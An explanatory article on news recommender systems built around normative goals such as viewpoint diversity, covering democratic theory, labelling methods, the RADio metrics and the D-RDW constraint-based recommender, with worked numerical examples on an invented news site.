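# Recommender systems optimised for normative objectives such as viewpoint diversity, balance and fairness

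## How recommenders normally rank, and what a normative objective changes

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, such as posts in a Facebook feed, videos on YouTube, openings on a jobs site or articles in a newspaper's app. Most of these systems rank items by how likely the user is to click, watch or buy them. A normative recommender (researchers also write "norm-aware") ranks at least partly by a value from another source, such as the law, an editorial policy or an idea of what citizens need to know. For example, a broadcaster might want its recommendations to include the views of every party in parliament, and a music service might want lesser-known artists to get a fair share of plays. Most of the detailed work concerns news, where the software takes over part of an editor's job.

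### From item pool to final list

Platforms keep their code private, so *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs their common design from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. The design is a pipeline with several stages, which an invented news site can illustrate. Parliament has just passed a carbon tax, and the site has 300 recent articles. One reader mostly opens football reports and, on rare visits to the politics pages, columns in favour of the tax.

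The 300 articles are the item pool. Automatic filters first remove articles the site is not allowed to show or chooses not to show, and mark doubtful ones to be ranked lower. A fast, rough model then cuts the pool to a candidate list of perhaps 50, because running the full model on every article at every visit would take too much computation. On a large platform, the pool can run to millions and the candidate list to about 500. The full model scores the candidates and sorts them by score. After a final re-ranking, the reader sees the top five articles as the recommendation list.

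Most of the score is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity, gives a simplified version for a social media feed:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here P(like) is the probability that this user will like this item, and so on. Suppose the news site uses the same formula, with viewing time measured in minutes. For an angry column on the carbon tax, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 8% of a comment, 5% of a share and half a minute of reading. The filters estimate a 5% chance that it is low-quality news and a 4% chance that it is clickbait. The column scores 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.50 + 2.00 − 0.35 − 0.40 = 2.09. A sober explainer on what the tax will cost households has a 6% chance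 of a like, 1% of a comment, 2% of a share, 0.4 minutes of reading and a 1% chance of each fault, so it scores 1.72. The column scores higher despite its larger penalties because its predicted comments, shares and reading time are all higher. Penalties like these are why Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

The formula scores each article independently, so the example reader's top five could easily be three columns in favour of the tax and two football reports. Re-ranking corrects this by considering the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any section of the list. If the news site allows only one article per topic, the top five become a pro-tax column, a football report, the weather, a film review and a celebrity wedding.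 A re-ranker can only choose from the candidates it receives, so it cannot restore articles by the tax's opponents if the rough model has already dropped them all.

News organisations often run something simpler. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 engineers and product owners at nine of them, including the BBC, DER SPIEGEL and Schibsted. Seven of the nine personalise some part of their service. Several use content-based methods, which recommend articles like those a user has already read, or collaborative filtering, which recommends articles that similar users have read. One bought an off-the-shelf system and added business rules for re-ranking and filtering. Another stopped personalising its news after six months because, an engineer there said, it "goes against the ethos of our organization in a way".

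### Why engagement became the training signal

Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, reading time, likes and shares, and the predictions a model makes from it. Developers fit the model to part of a log of what past users saw and did, then test how well it predicts the rest. "Accuracy" in this field usually means performance on that test.

Developers could instead ask people what they want, and early systems often relied on ratings. Behavioural data has practical advantages, which Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace to technical work from 2008. It is far more plentiful than ratings, it avoids the problem that three stars may mean different things to different people, and it records what users do, which may differ from what they say. Developers must still choose which behaviour to count, and the choice matters. Around 2011–2012 YouTube moved from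 click-through rate (the share of people shown a video who click on it) to watch time and session length. One explanation is that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, whereas people tend to keep watching a video that delivers what it promised. Another, which Gamba and colleagues point out is compatible with the first, is that longer sessions bring in more revenue because they carry more advertisements.

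*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) argues that clicks and time on page often became the targets for news recommenders because they met a business need and the data were available, with little thought for the democratic mission of the media. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which the system promotes articles like those the user has read, the user reads some of them, and the system treats the new clicks as further evidence of the user's taste.

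According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals in high-volume settings disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Better measurement might solve this problem. The case for a normative objective goes further, because even a perfect measure of what each user wants would leave out what a newsroom owes to the public. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, accept that nobody wants irrelevant news but still see catering fully to audience demand as a problem for journalism.

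### What makes an objective normative

Heitz, in *Classification of Normative Recommender Systems*, calls a system normative when its goal is shaped by values from outside the recommender rather than by a target score for something like accuracy or click-through rate. If a user's history is 70% sport and 30% politics, a developer can calibrate the list to match those shares, and many do, but the user's own behaviour still sets the goal. A publisher who decides that 15% of everyone's list should mention opposition parties has set a normative goal. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) draws this contrast between fitting each user's history and pursuing one objective across all users.

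Banning bad content does not define an objective, so someone has to state one. For example, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a rule against false information does not determine which true articles to show.

Many systems add variety without a normative goal. Thorburn and colleagues list preventing boredom among the purposes of re-ranking, and Brown observes that re-ranking for diversity typically serves long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which behaviours predict that an occasional user will become a regular one. Deep engagement with diverse content was among the strongest predictors. Shallow engagement with diverse content also had a positive association at first, but it turned negative once the analysis controlled for how many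 items a user had seen. An operator who cares only about retention would therefore promote diverse content that users engage with deeply, not variety that they only skim.

The news site could have adopted its rule of one article per topic to prevent boredom or on principle. If readers began to leave because of the rule, an operator who had adopted it to prevent boredom would drop it, while one who had adopted it on principle would have a reason to keep it despite losing them. The code would be the same in both cases, so nobody can tell whether the goal is normative by reading the software alone. Heitz accepts that there is no general test for which goals count as normative and leaves the question to case-by-case discussion, which seems right.

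### Two meanings of diversity

Computer scientists usually define diversity as the opposite of similarity. The standard measure, intra-list distance, is the average difference between every pair of items in the list. To compare two articles, developers commonly count how often each word appears in each one, or convert each text into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compute how similar the two sets of numbers are.

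For some tasks this is just what the user needs. In an example from Vrijenhoek and colleagues, someone who searches for "orange" may mean the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family or a river in Namibia, so a good page of results covers them all.

Average pairwise distance is a poor measure of viewpoint diversity when a carbon tax is the day's main question. Articles for and against the tax use much the same words, so two of them might be only 0.3 apart, while two articles on different topics might be 0.9 apart. A list with one pro-tax column, a football report, a weather forecast, a film review and a wedding story has ten pairs, all 0.9 apart, so it scores 0.90. Replacing the film review and the wedding story with a column against the tax and a trade union's view of it reduces three of the ten distances to 0.3 and the score to 0.72. An editor would call the second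 list more diverse because it gives readers three positions on the tax instead of one.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, call the two ideas descriptive and normative diversity, and warn that a list can do well on the usual measures and still fail newsroom editors' criteria. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses the same terms and ties normative diversity to the inclusion of voices and opinions. In principle, a developer could adapt intra-list distance to measure how far apart two articles' viewpoints are. That would help in the carbon tax case, but the average would still compare articles only with one another. With two camps, it is highest when the list is split as evenly as possible between them, even if the outlet's policy is to give each camp space in proportion to its support. Whether equal or proportional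 space is right depends on the purpose of the news list.

### Four democratic recommenders

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, took that question to democratic theory and came back with several answers. The article develops a liberal, a participatory and a deliberative recommender and sketches a critical one. Applied to the carbon tax and the football reader, they give four quite different lists:

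| Recommender | Coverage of the tax | Rest of the list | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | One clear report of the vote | Football, in as much depth as the reader likes | Whatever the reader prefers |
| Participatory | Main camps, in proportion to their support, with background | Some sport, plus other issues that citizens should know about | Engaging, can be emotional |
| Deliberative | Main positions, with equal space, including a good case against the tax | Commentary and discussion of other public disputes | Calm and reasoned |
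| Critical | Miners facing layoffs, tenants who cannot pay for heating | Other people whom the news tends to overlook | Can be angry or provocative |

In liberal theory, good citizens need to know enough to vote and may otherwise read or watch whatever they like, including celebrity news and cat videos. The media should warn people in a crisis and report the parties' platforms before an election. No opinion should be deliberately excluded, but nobody has a right to an audience. Even a filter bubble (a feed that shows people only what suits them) can be useful if it lets someone become an expert.

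The liberal model only partly resembles the ordinary click-driven recommender, although Helberger says the first wave of recommenders corresponded to it. The liberal value is autonomy, so the system has to identify what users actually want, let them change its settings, respect their privacy and refrain from nudging them. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires, the ones they endorse on reflection, because behavioural signals are weak evidence of them. If so, a feed that holds readers longer than they would like also fails by liberal standards.

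Participatory theory is more demanding because citizens share in governing, so they need in-depth information about all the significant interests in society. The recommender becomes a tool for editorial curation and may steer a reader who prefers football towards politics. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues turn this into a design rule that users should see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles, at a level of difficulty that suits them.

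Deliberative theorists hold that people form their opinions through argument. They value equal space for different views over proportional space, because an opinion held by few may still change minds. A personalised recommender can use a reader's history to pick out views that reader has not met, such as the case against a tax. It could just as easily use the same data to hide them, and Helberger sees both the greatest opportunity and the deepest threat under the deliberative model.

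Defenders of the critical recommender argue that a preference for calm and consensus hides real inequality and favours people who already speak in the approved style. They therefore want recommendations to give prominence to marginalised people and leave room for anger. Helberger doubts that such a recommender would develop under normal market conditions and suggests that civil rights groups and public service media are more likely to offer one.

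A list can meet one of these standards and fail another. A participatory editor would welcome rousing articles that bring people to a public meeting on the tax, but they would worry a deliberative editor. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard, and *Recommenders with a mission* leaves the choice of model to each media company. The four models also don't cover all of democratic theory. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) objects that work on news recommenders draws on a narrow set of liberal and deliberative ideas and often ignores agonism, which treats conflict between political opponents as a permanent part of democracy. The critical recommender partly overlaps with agonism, since its defenders also think deliberation overvalues agreement.

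After choosing a model, an outlet must still decide how much of its pipeline will follow it. Some pipelines follow a normative objective at every step that selects or orders articles. Mixed pipelines also optimise engagement, in the recommendation model, in one term of the score or in later re-ranking. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* describes a mixed pipeline that moves everyone's list towards the publisher's objective while trying to preserve engagement and personalisation. Heitz makes a similar distinction within the re-ranking stage, because a model trained on clicks can supply the candidates even when every later step follows a norm.

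## Turning a value into a target and a measurement

Suppose the editors of the news site decide that readers should meet both sides of the carbon tax dispute. Before software can act on that decision, the site needs to choose a property of articles that represents a side, label every article, set a target share for each label and decide how to measure how far real lists fall from the target. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to catch later, because the final measure only compares one set of labels with another.

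### Choosing the property

The same article can count towards the government's share of the list under one property and its opponents' share under another. For example, in an interview, a coal miner who expects to lose his job calls the finance minister a liar. If the property is the party mentioned, the interview counts towards the governing party because it names that party's minister. If the property is the stance taken, the interview counts against the tax. A sentiment label would record only that the text is strongly negative.

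Designers often choose a measure because it is convenient. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a news recommender from the University of Zurich that uses an article's category as a proxy for its topic, the parties it mentions for its viewpoint and its sentiment for its emotion. These properties are easy to quantify, and newsroom editors already use the terms.

The measurement also depends on how finely articles are categorised. In a longer 2024 version of the *RADio* paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured how far recommendations on MSN News differed from each reader's history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the same recommendations, the average was around 0.6 when they sorted articles into broad categories such as sport, and around 0.8 when they used subcategories such as baseball.

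### Labelling the articles

Labelling hundreds of articles a day by hand is difficult, so most researchers use software. To label articles by party, the software finds the names of people and organisations in the text, looks them up in Wikidata (a structured database related to Wikipedia), checks whether each is a politician or a party, and records the party. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a table that the user fills in to assign each party to the government, the opposition or a third group for independent and foreign parties.

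Each stage can fail. In a 2024 paper on a simplified version of RADio, Vrijenhoek warns that the software may recognise "Barack Obama" but miss "President Obama", and that an election can make old results invalid. Vrijenhoek expects the method to work well enough in a short experiment with known politicians, but had no correctly labelled articles to test it on, so its error rate is unknown.

Even perfect party labelling would misclassify the miner's interview, because an article can mention a party without presenting its views. A party gets as many mentions when its critics attack it as when it explains its own policy. An article that quotes only a trade union and a tenants' group mentions no party, so the software groups it with football coverage.

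RADio's first label for minority voices was even rougher. Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a person as a minority voice if the software found the name in an article but could not link it to a Wikipedia page, a rule they admit is "largely oversimplified". It would include an obscure executive but exclude a famous politician from an ethnic minority.

Sentiment labels record tone, not position. The software scores each article from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and cheerful columns for and against the tax may get the same score. The Zurich researchers used a model developed for tweets and sorted its scores into four buckets, with boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A plain factual report that scores exactly 0 therefore counts as "somewhat positive", while articles at −0.49 and −0.51 land in different buckets. A calm report of a fatal accident may also be scored strongly negative because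 of its subject.

News frames come closer to what an editor means by a perspective. Framing a story means selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out. A story about the carbon tax, for example, can be framed around household budgets, fairness between regions or the government's chances of re-election. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* uses a classifier that gives each article one main frame from a list of 15. The classifier matched the human label for 67% of articles in its own test set of US articles, but for only 53% of 300 Portuguese articles. It did especially badly on Portuguese articles with abstract or infrequent frames, such as morality, fairness and equality, and quality of life.

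In the recommendation experiments, the classifier often assigned frames that it recognises poorly. It gave half of the articles in a Danish dataset one of two such frames, morality (33%) or fairness and equality (17%). In a Brazilian dataset, its most common label was quality of life, at 28%. If a system spreads its recommendations across these frames, some of the apparent diversity may come from classification errors. Even a correct frame does not identify an article's position, since an article about household budgets can argue for or against a tax.

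A developer could label stance directly, but people do not always agree on what stance a text takes. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine, two people judged whether each of 150 sentences favoured someone or something, opposed it or took no stance. They agreed on 86% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). A language model's kappa with the two people was 0.62 and 0.58. Agreement was lower in *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation in which four graduate students sorted 40 statements into oppose, neutral and support. All four agreed on only 37.5% of the statements. In 94% of comparisons, a language model came at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student did.

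The second result reflects well on the model but suggests that the label is unreliable. If people cannot agree on a statement's stance, software that matches a typical person will often give answers that other reasonable people would reject. *Beyond Polarization* recommends combining many statements to get stable results for a group. That works for a study of a whole debate, but a recommendation list may have only five articles, and one wrong label changes its balance by 20 percentage points.

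Experts can reduce their disagreements by discussing them. AllSides, which rates the political leaning of American news, labels articles left, centre or right after several rounds of review by its staff. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) uses 9,830 of these labels as its human baseline. The process is slow for articles that readers lose interest in within a day, and the three labels are too coarse for a dispute between parties on the same side.

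Some broadcasters label a different property, an item's value to the public. At Swedish Radio, journalists mark whether their own stories meet public service goals. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and factors the answers into its recommendations. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe both schemes and propose another that would also collect ratings from people who had not chosen to watch or read the item. A nationally representative panel of Australians would rate articles from a month of News.com.au for personal interest and public interest, and then on narrower aspects of public value. A model would predict ratings for other articles from features of their headlines, such as how often people look up the names on Wikipedia, how emotional or surprising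 the wording is and how closely it resembles clickbait.

Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the proposal, so nobody knows how well the scores would carry over. The headline features are a reason for doubt, because two headlines could name the same minister in the same tone and get similar scores even if one story exposed a bribe and the other described a holiday. Public value also differs from viewpoint. If most of the panel supports the carbon tax, a simple average might rate the case against it as less valuable. Meese and Herbertson hope to protect minority views by using several civic profiles instead of one national average.

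### Setting the shares

Once the articles have labels, the outlet can write a normative target distribution, which gives the share of the list that each kind of article ought to have. Li and colleagues tested theirs on EB-NeRD, a dataset of articles and clicks from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. They wanted every reader's list of 20 articles to match these shares:

| Articles | Target share | Places in a list of 20 | Actual share of the dataset |
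|---|---|---|---|
| Mention governing parties or their supporters | 15% | 3 | 2.66% |
| Mention opposition parties | 15% | 3 | 0.88% |
| Mention both government and opposition | 15% | 3 | 0.41% |
| Mention independent or foreign parties | 15% | 3 | 16.96% |
| Mention no party | 40% | 8 | 79.09% |
| Negative | 20% | 4 | 9.51% |
| Somewhat negative | 30% | 6 | 58.01% |
| Somewhat positive | 30% | 6 | 30.01% |
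| Positive | 20% | 4 | 2.48% |

The party shares and the sentiment shares apply to the same 20 articles, so a negative article about the opposition counts towards both. An article that mentions a foreign party goes into the fourth bucket even if it also mentions a Danish one.

The target is hardest to meet for articles that mention both government and opposition, because it requires 37 times their actual share of 0.41%. Li and colleagues do not say which item pool the actual shares describe, so the number of such articles is unclear. It would be about 47 in the version of EB-NeRD that Heitz and colleagues report using, which has 11,421 articles, but about 18 in the test pool of just over 4,400 articles that supplied the recommendation lists.

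Each of the 15,339 test users needs three articles from this small stock. With 18 available, each article has to appear in a sixth of all lists on average, or about 2,560, and a reader could get only six lists without repeats. With 47, each would appear in about one list in 16, and a reader could get 15 lists without repeats.

A smaller outlet could not meet the target. At a rate of 0.41%, a pool needs about 730 articles to contain, on average, three in which both sides appear. The invented news site has 300 recent articles, so it could expect about one, and a candidate list of 50 would usually contain none. Changing the ranking method would not fix this shortage, but the site could lower the target share, accept that some lists will miss it, or ask its journalists to write more such articles.

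Labelling errors also matter more when few articles belong in a bucket. Suppose 18 articles in a pool of 4,400 actually mention both sides, and the software finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 16 articles correctly and 44 wrongly. Almost three quarters of the bucket would be mistakes, and every reader's list would still reserve three places for articles from it.

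Choosing the percentages takes judgement, because democratic theory offers no basis for giving the opposition 15% of a list instead of 10%. Li and colleagues call their target one of many possible ways to put deliberative diversity into practice. The party half fits the deliberative model fairly well, since government and opposition get equal space. The sentiment half is harder to defend, because Helberger's deliberative recommender favours a calm tone, yet the target gives 40% of the list to the extreme negative and positive buckets, which hold only 12% of the dataset. Li and colleagues interpret the model as requiring a diversity of emotions. An editor using the same theory could reasonably choose the opposite target, so it matters who has the authority to set it.

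### Balancing the training data

A developer can use the labels before any model runs, by changing the data the model learns from. The full log contains few articles that mention both government and opposition, so a model trained on it learns little about who would read them. Stratified sampling sorts the articles into groups by label and draws from each group separately, so the developer can choose how many articles come from each. For example, the software from Heitz and colleagues can produce training and test sets with an equal distribution of political parties. It can also group users by how diverse their reading is and control how many from each group go into each set.

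Cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards most of the data when one label is rare. If the smallest party bucket in EB-NeRD has 47 articles, taking 47 from each of the five buckets leaves 235 articles, or 2% of the dataset. The developer could keep everything and repeat the rare articles until they match the largest bucket, but each would appear about 190 times. The model might learn the quirks of those 47 articles and little about political news in general.

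Balanced training data do not guarantee a balanced list. The model ranks articles by predicted clicks, so a reader who clicks on football will still get football. Heitz and colleagues offer the sampling methods mainly as a way to study how a model responds to changes in its data. A developer who also balances the test set has to interpret the accuracy score with care, because it is measured on a mix of articles that no reader of the site encounters.

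### Measuring the distance

To check whether a list meets its target, a developer needs a number for the gap between two sets of shares. RADio, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(x) be the share of label x in the reference, Q(x) its share in the recommendation list and M(x) the average of the two. The divergence is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

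where each sum runs over all the labels. A guessing game helps to explain it. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the reference and the list, draws an article from the chosen one and reveals only its label. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the label gives about which one the article came from. If the shares are identical, the label gives no information and the divergence is 0. If the two have no labels in common, the label settles the matter and the divergence is 1.

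RADio reports the square root of this number, which behaves like an ordinary distance in that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence lacks that property. It also changes when the two distributions are swapped and has no upper limit, so its scores are harder to compare.

Suppose the news site's target is an even split between articles for and against the carbon tax, and one reader gets ten articles on it, eight for and two against. The averages M are 65% and 35%. The two sums are:

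- Reference: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.35) = 0.068
- List: 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.35) = 0.078

Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.073 bits, and the square root is 0.27.

This calculation ignores the order of the list, although readers are much more likely to see the first article than the tenth. RADio therefore gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The weighted share of a label is the total weight of the articles that carry it, divided by the total weight of the whole list. In a list of ten, the first article has 34% of the weight and the last has 3%. Moving the two articles against the tax changes the result a great deal:

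| Position of the two articles against the tax | Their share of the list | Divergence in bits | RADio score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored | 20% | 0.073 | 0.27 |
| First and second | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Ninth and tenth | 7% | 0.177 | 0.42 |

With the two opposing articles at the top, the list counts as evenly split even though eight of its ten articles support the tax. That is accurate for a reader who stops after the fourth headline, having seen two articles on each side, but not for one who reads to the end. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also considered a gentler discount, 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which would give the top two articles 36% of the weight instead of 51%. They preferred the steeper one because readers of news sites interact with only a small fraction of what is available. In their tests, scores settled after about ten articles because articles lower in the list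 get very little weight. An outlet with data on how far its readers scroll could use its own weights instead of either formula.

### The five RADio measures

RADio applies this calculation to five ideas from democratic theory. They differ in what they count and in the reference against which they compare it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also set out which scores each of Helberger's four models would want. A dash means that the model makes no particular demand:

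| Measure | What it counts | Reference | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Article categories | The reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the text | The reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events | Other readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | Item pool | – | Medium | Low | High |
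| Representation | Viewpoints, such as parties | Item pool | – | Match the pool | Equal shares | Reverse the pool |
| Alternative voices | Speakers from minority or protected groups | Item pool | – | Medium | – | High |

Calibration is the measure closest to ordinary personalisation. If the football reader's list has the same mix of topics as his history, his topic calibration score is 0. RADio also weights the history by rank, so recent reading counts for more. The complexity version uses a readability formula to check whether the recommended articles are about as difficult as the ones he usually reads.

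Fragmentation compares readers with one another. The software first groups articles about the same event, so two readers who get different reports of the carbon tax vote still have that event in common. Comparing every pair of readers would take too long on a large site, so RADio samples pairs at random.

To measure activation, RADio uses the absolute value of the sentiment score, so a furious article and a jubilant one count the same. The last two measures, representation and alternative voices, both concern viewpoint diversity, but the first covers the views in an article and the second covers the people who express them. An interview in which a miner repeats the opposition's argument might improve alternative voices without adding anything new to representation.

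### Reading a high score

A high score means only that a list is far from its reference. If the football reader's list fills with politics, his topic calibration score rises. A liberal editor would conclude that the system is ignoring what the reader wants, while a participatory editor might conclude that it is working as intended.

Even when a norm calls for a list to differ from the item pool, the score does not show the direction of the difference. Suppose 70% of a site's political articles mention the government and 30% the opposition, and an editor who follows the critical model wants to reverse those shares. A list that reverses them has a representation score of 0.34, ignoring rank, while a list that mentions only the government scores 0.41. An algorithm that maximised the score would therefore choose the second list, even though the editor wanted to give the opposition more coverage.

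Similarly, in the Zurich results, lists that missed the party target got better representation scores than lists that met it. Because EB-NeRD's parties and sentiments have unequal shares, Li and colleagues aim for a large divergence from the dataset and list 1 as the ideal representation score. A list drawn from the pool cannot reach 1, because it always has labels in common with the pool. Their own system met its party target and scored 0.556. On the same data, Heitz and colleagues tested other re-rankers, which simulate a user's clicks and then penalise articles resembling the clicked ones. Those scored between 0.73 and 0.74 but were much further from the party target. Their Gini coefficient for parties, which is 0 when every bucket has the same share and close to 1 when one bucket has nearly everything, was about 0.85, while the target's is 0.25.

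The two groups also disagree about activation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want a deliberative recommender to score low on it, while Li and colleagues, who set out to build one, want it to score high.

The same recommender setting can affect measured diversity differently in different datasets. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* varies how strongly the system favours or avoids news frames that a user has already read. In the Brazilian dataset, frame representation diverged most from the pool (0.50) when the system avoided familiar frames as strongly as possible. In the Danish dataset, it diverged most (0.74) when the system favoured them as strongly as possible. The paper mostly treats higher divergence as a gain in diversity, but acknowledges that this depends on the purpose of the recommender.

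Random selection can also produce high scores. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared six recommenders on MSN News data, it had the highest divergence on every measure. Its representation score was 0.26, against 0.12 to 0.14 for the four neural models. The researchers suggest optimising directly for the chosen values rather than using random selection, even though the scores alone would favour it for an outlet's critical section called "A different perspective".

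Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. LSTUR, one of those neural models, had a representation score of 0.13 in that experiment and 0.30 when Heitz and colleagues ran it on a smaller version of the same dataset. The first experiment used the top ten articles, weighted by rank, while the second used the top 20 without weights. The two experiments also used different party labels and item pools.

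The choice of reference can also hide an imbalance. If nine out of ten articles in the pool support the carbon tax, a list with the same proportion has a representation score of 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that RADio cannot detect a skewed reference and suggest looking outside the outlet, for instance to competitors' output or the parties' shares in government. Those references are also biased, but comparing against them would reveal the outlet's own slant.

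When an outlet has already written down its target shares, the simplest solution is to measure how far a list diverges from them. The best score is then zero, whatever the norm. A Gini coefficient cannot measure this divergence because it ignores which bucket is which. For example, a list with 40% opposition articles and 15% in each of the other buckets has the same Gini coefficient as the Zurich target, 0.25. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target would distinguish the two. However, it would still treat all labels as equally far apart, so replacing a left-wing party with its closest ally would worsen the score as much as replacing it with the far right.

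The outlet must also decide how soon each reader should receive the target mix. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried scoring each list together with earlier ones, giving recent lists more weight. Over time, average topic divergence from readers' histories fell by 0.06 for the neural models. It also fell by 0.03 for random selection, probably because a larger set of articles is more likely to include the small categories. About half of the neural models' improvement may therefore come from counting more articles. Longer periods suit the news, since a site could give the tax's opponents more space on days when it has good articles by them. But a reader who visits only once that week would still get only that day's mix.

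## Models that build viewpoint diversity into the selection

A developer can make a recommender follow a target in several ways. One is to have an ordinary model score the articles and a solver then pick the highest-scoring set that satisfies a constraint on the number of each kind. Another is to penalise scores that go against the target by adding a term to the training loss, the measure of error that a model learns to reduce. The target can also be part of the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring the most reward.

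Only the loss term and the reward train the model on the norm. With a constraint, the solver applies the target to each list, and the model learns nothing about opposing views. Editors can therefore change the target and see the effect in the next list, whereas a model trained on the norm usually needs retraining. A constraint is also met exactly whenever a solution exists. A penalty does not guarantee this, because training may produce a model that misses the target but predicts clicks well enough to offset the penalty.

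### A constraint on the list

Diversity-Driven Random Walks (D-RDW), the system for which Li and colleagues wrote the Zurich target, works by constraint. It starts with a graph in which each reader and each article is a point, and a line joins each reader to every article they have clicked. A new article has no clicks, so the software links it to all the readers of the three articles in the graph whose text is most similar to it. This may help viewpoint diversity, because similar wording could link a new column against the carbon tax to people who read columns in favour of the tax.

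The software then simulates random walks of three hops, starting from the reader who will receive the list. Each walk goes to an article the reader has clicked, then to a person who clicked it, then to an article that person clicked. Suppose the football reader has clicked only a match report and a pro-tax column. The column has one other reader, who has clicked three articles, including an interview with the finance minister. A walk has a 1/2 chance of going to the column, then a 1/2 chance of continuing to the other reader instead of returning to the football reader, and then a 1/3 chance of ending at the interview, so this route's probability is 1/12. An article's walk probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it. The software then removes the articles the reader has already read.

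So far this is ordinary collaborative filtering. The norm enters when D-RDW solves a binary integer programme, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is either 0 or 1. Each candidate article gets one unknown, which is 1 if the article goes into the list and 0 if it does not. Suppose the news site wants a list of two articles, one that mentions the government and one that mentions the opposition, with one positive and one negative in tone. It has four candidates:

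| Article | Party mentioned | Tone | Walk probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minister's column in praise of the carbon tax | Government | Positive | 0.40 |
| 2. Report on late tax rebates | Government | Negative | 0.30 |
| 3. Column ridiculing the tax's opponents | Opposition | Negative | 0.20 |
| 4. Opposition leader's alternative to the tax | Opposition | Positive | 0.10 |

The programme is to maximise

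0.40x₁ + 0.30x₂ + 0.20x₃ + 0.10x₄

subject to

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 2 (two articles)
- x₁ + x₂ = 1 (one that mentions the government)
- x₁ + x₄ = 1 (one positive)

The other two requirements follow from these. If x₁ is 1, then x₂ and x₄ must be 0, so x₃ is 1 and the total is 0.60. If x₁ is 0, then x₂ and x₄ must be 1 and the total is 0.40. D-RDW therefore recommends articles 1 and 3. Without the constraints, it would have selected articles 1 and 2, with a total of 0.70.

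Both solutions meet the target, so the model chooses between them by walk probability, which comes from clicks. The norm requires a place for the opposition, but the clicks of people with similar histories determine which article fills it. Here that article only ridicules the opposition, so the reader gets two articles in favour of the tax. Li and colleagues let developers replace walk probability with any other number, such as how recent an article is. If articles 2 and 4 were the newest, they would then be selected. Clicks would still matter, because the walks determine which articles become candidates.

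The constraint also doesn't control the order of the articles. D-RDW can sort the finished list by walk probability, which could put every opposition article at the bottom, where few readers look. An optional last step spaces out articles from the same category, but it doesn't spread out parties or viewpoints.

### When no list meets the target

If no set of candidates has the right shares, D-RDW shortens the list one place at a time until it finds a set that does. If the list then has fewer than 20 articles, D-RDW lengthens the walks and tries again with more candidates. It adds two hops each time because a walk that starts at a reader ends at an article only after an odd number of hops. If the list is still too short when the walks reach their maximum length, the software keeps the longest list it can build and fills the remaining places with randomly selected articles.

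No list shorter than 20 items can match the Zurich target's 15% shares exactly, since 15% of 19, for example, is 2.85. Li and colleagues do not explain how the procedure handles fractions in shorter lists. Unless the software rounds them, it would find no acceptable shorter list and would fill all 20 places at random.

Even with rounding, a shortage of one kind of article can leave most of the list to be chosen at random. Suppose about 15% of a 20-article list should mention both government and opposition, but only one candidate does. One article is about 15% of seven, so D-RDW would choose seven articles by the norm and the other 13 at random. On a site like Ekstra Bladet, where 79% of articles mention no party, about ten of those 13 would mention none. The list would look like any other, so an outlet that uses D-RDW should record how often it falls back on random articles.

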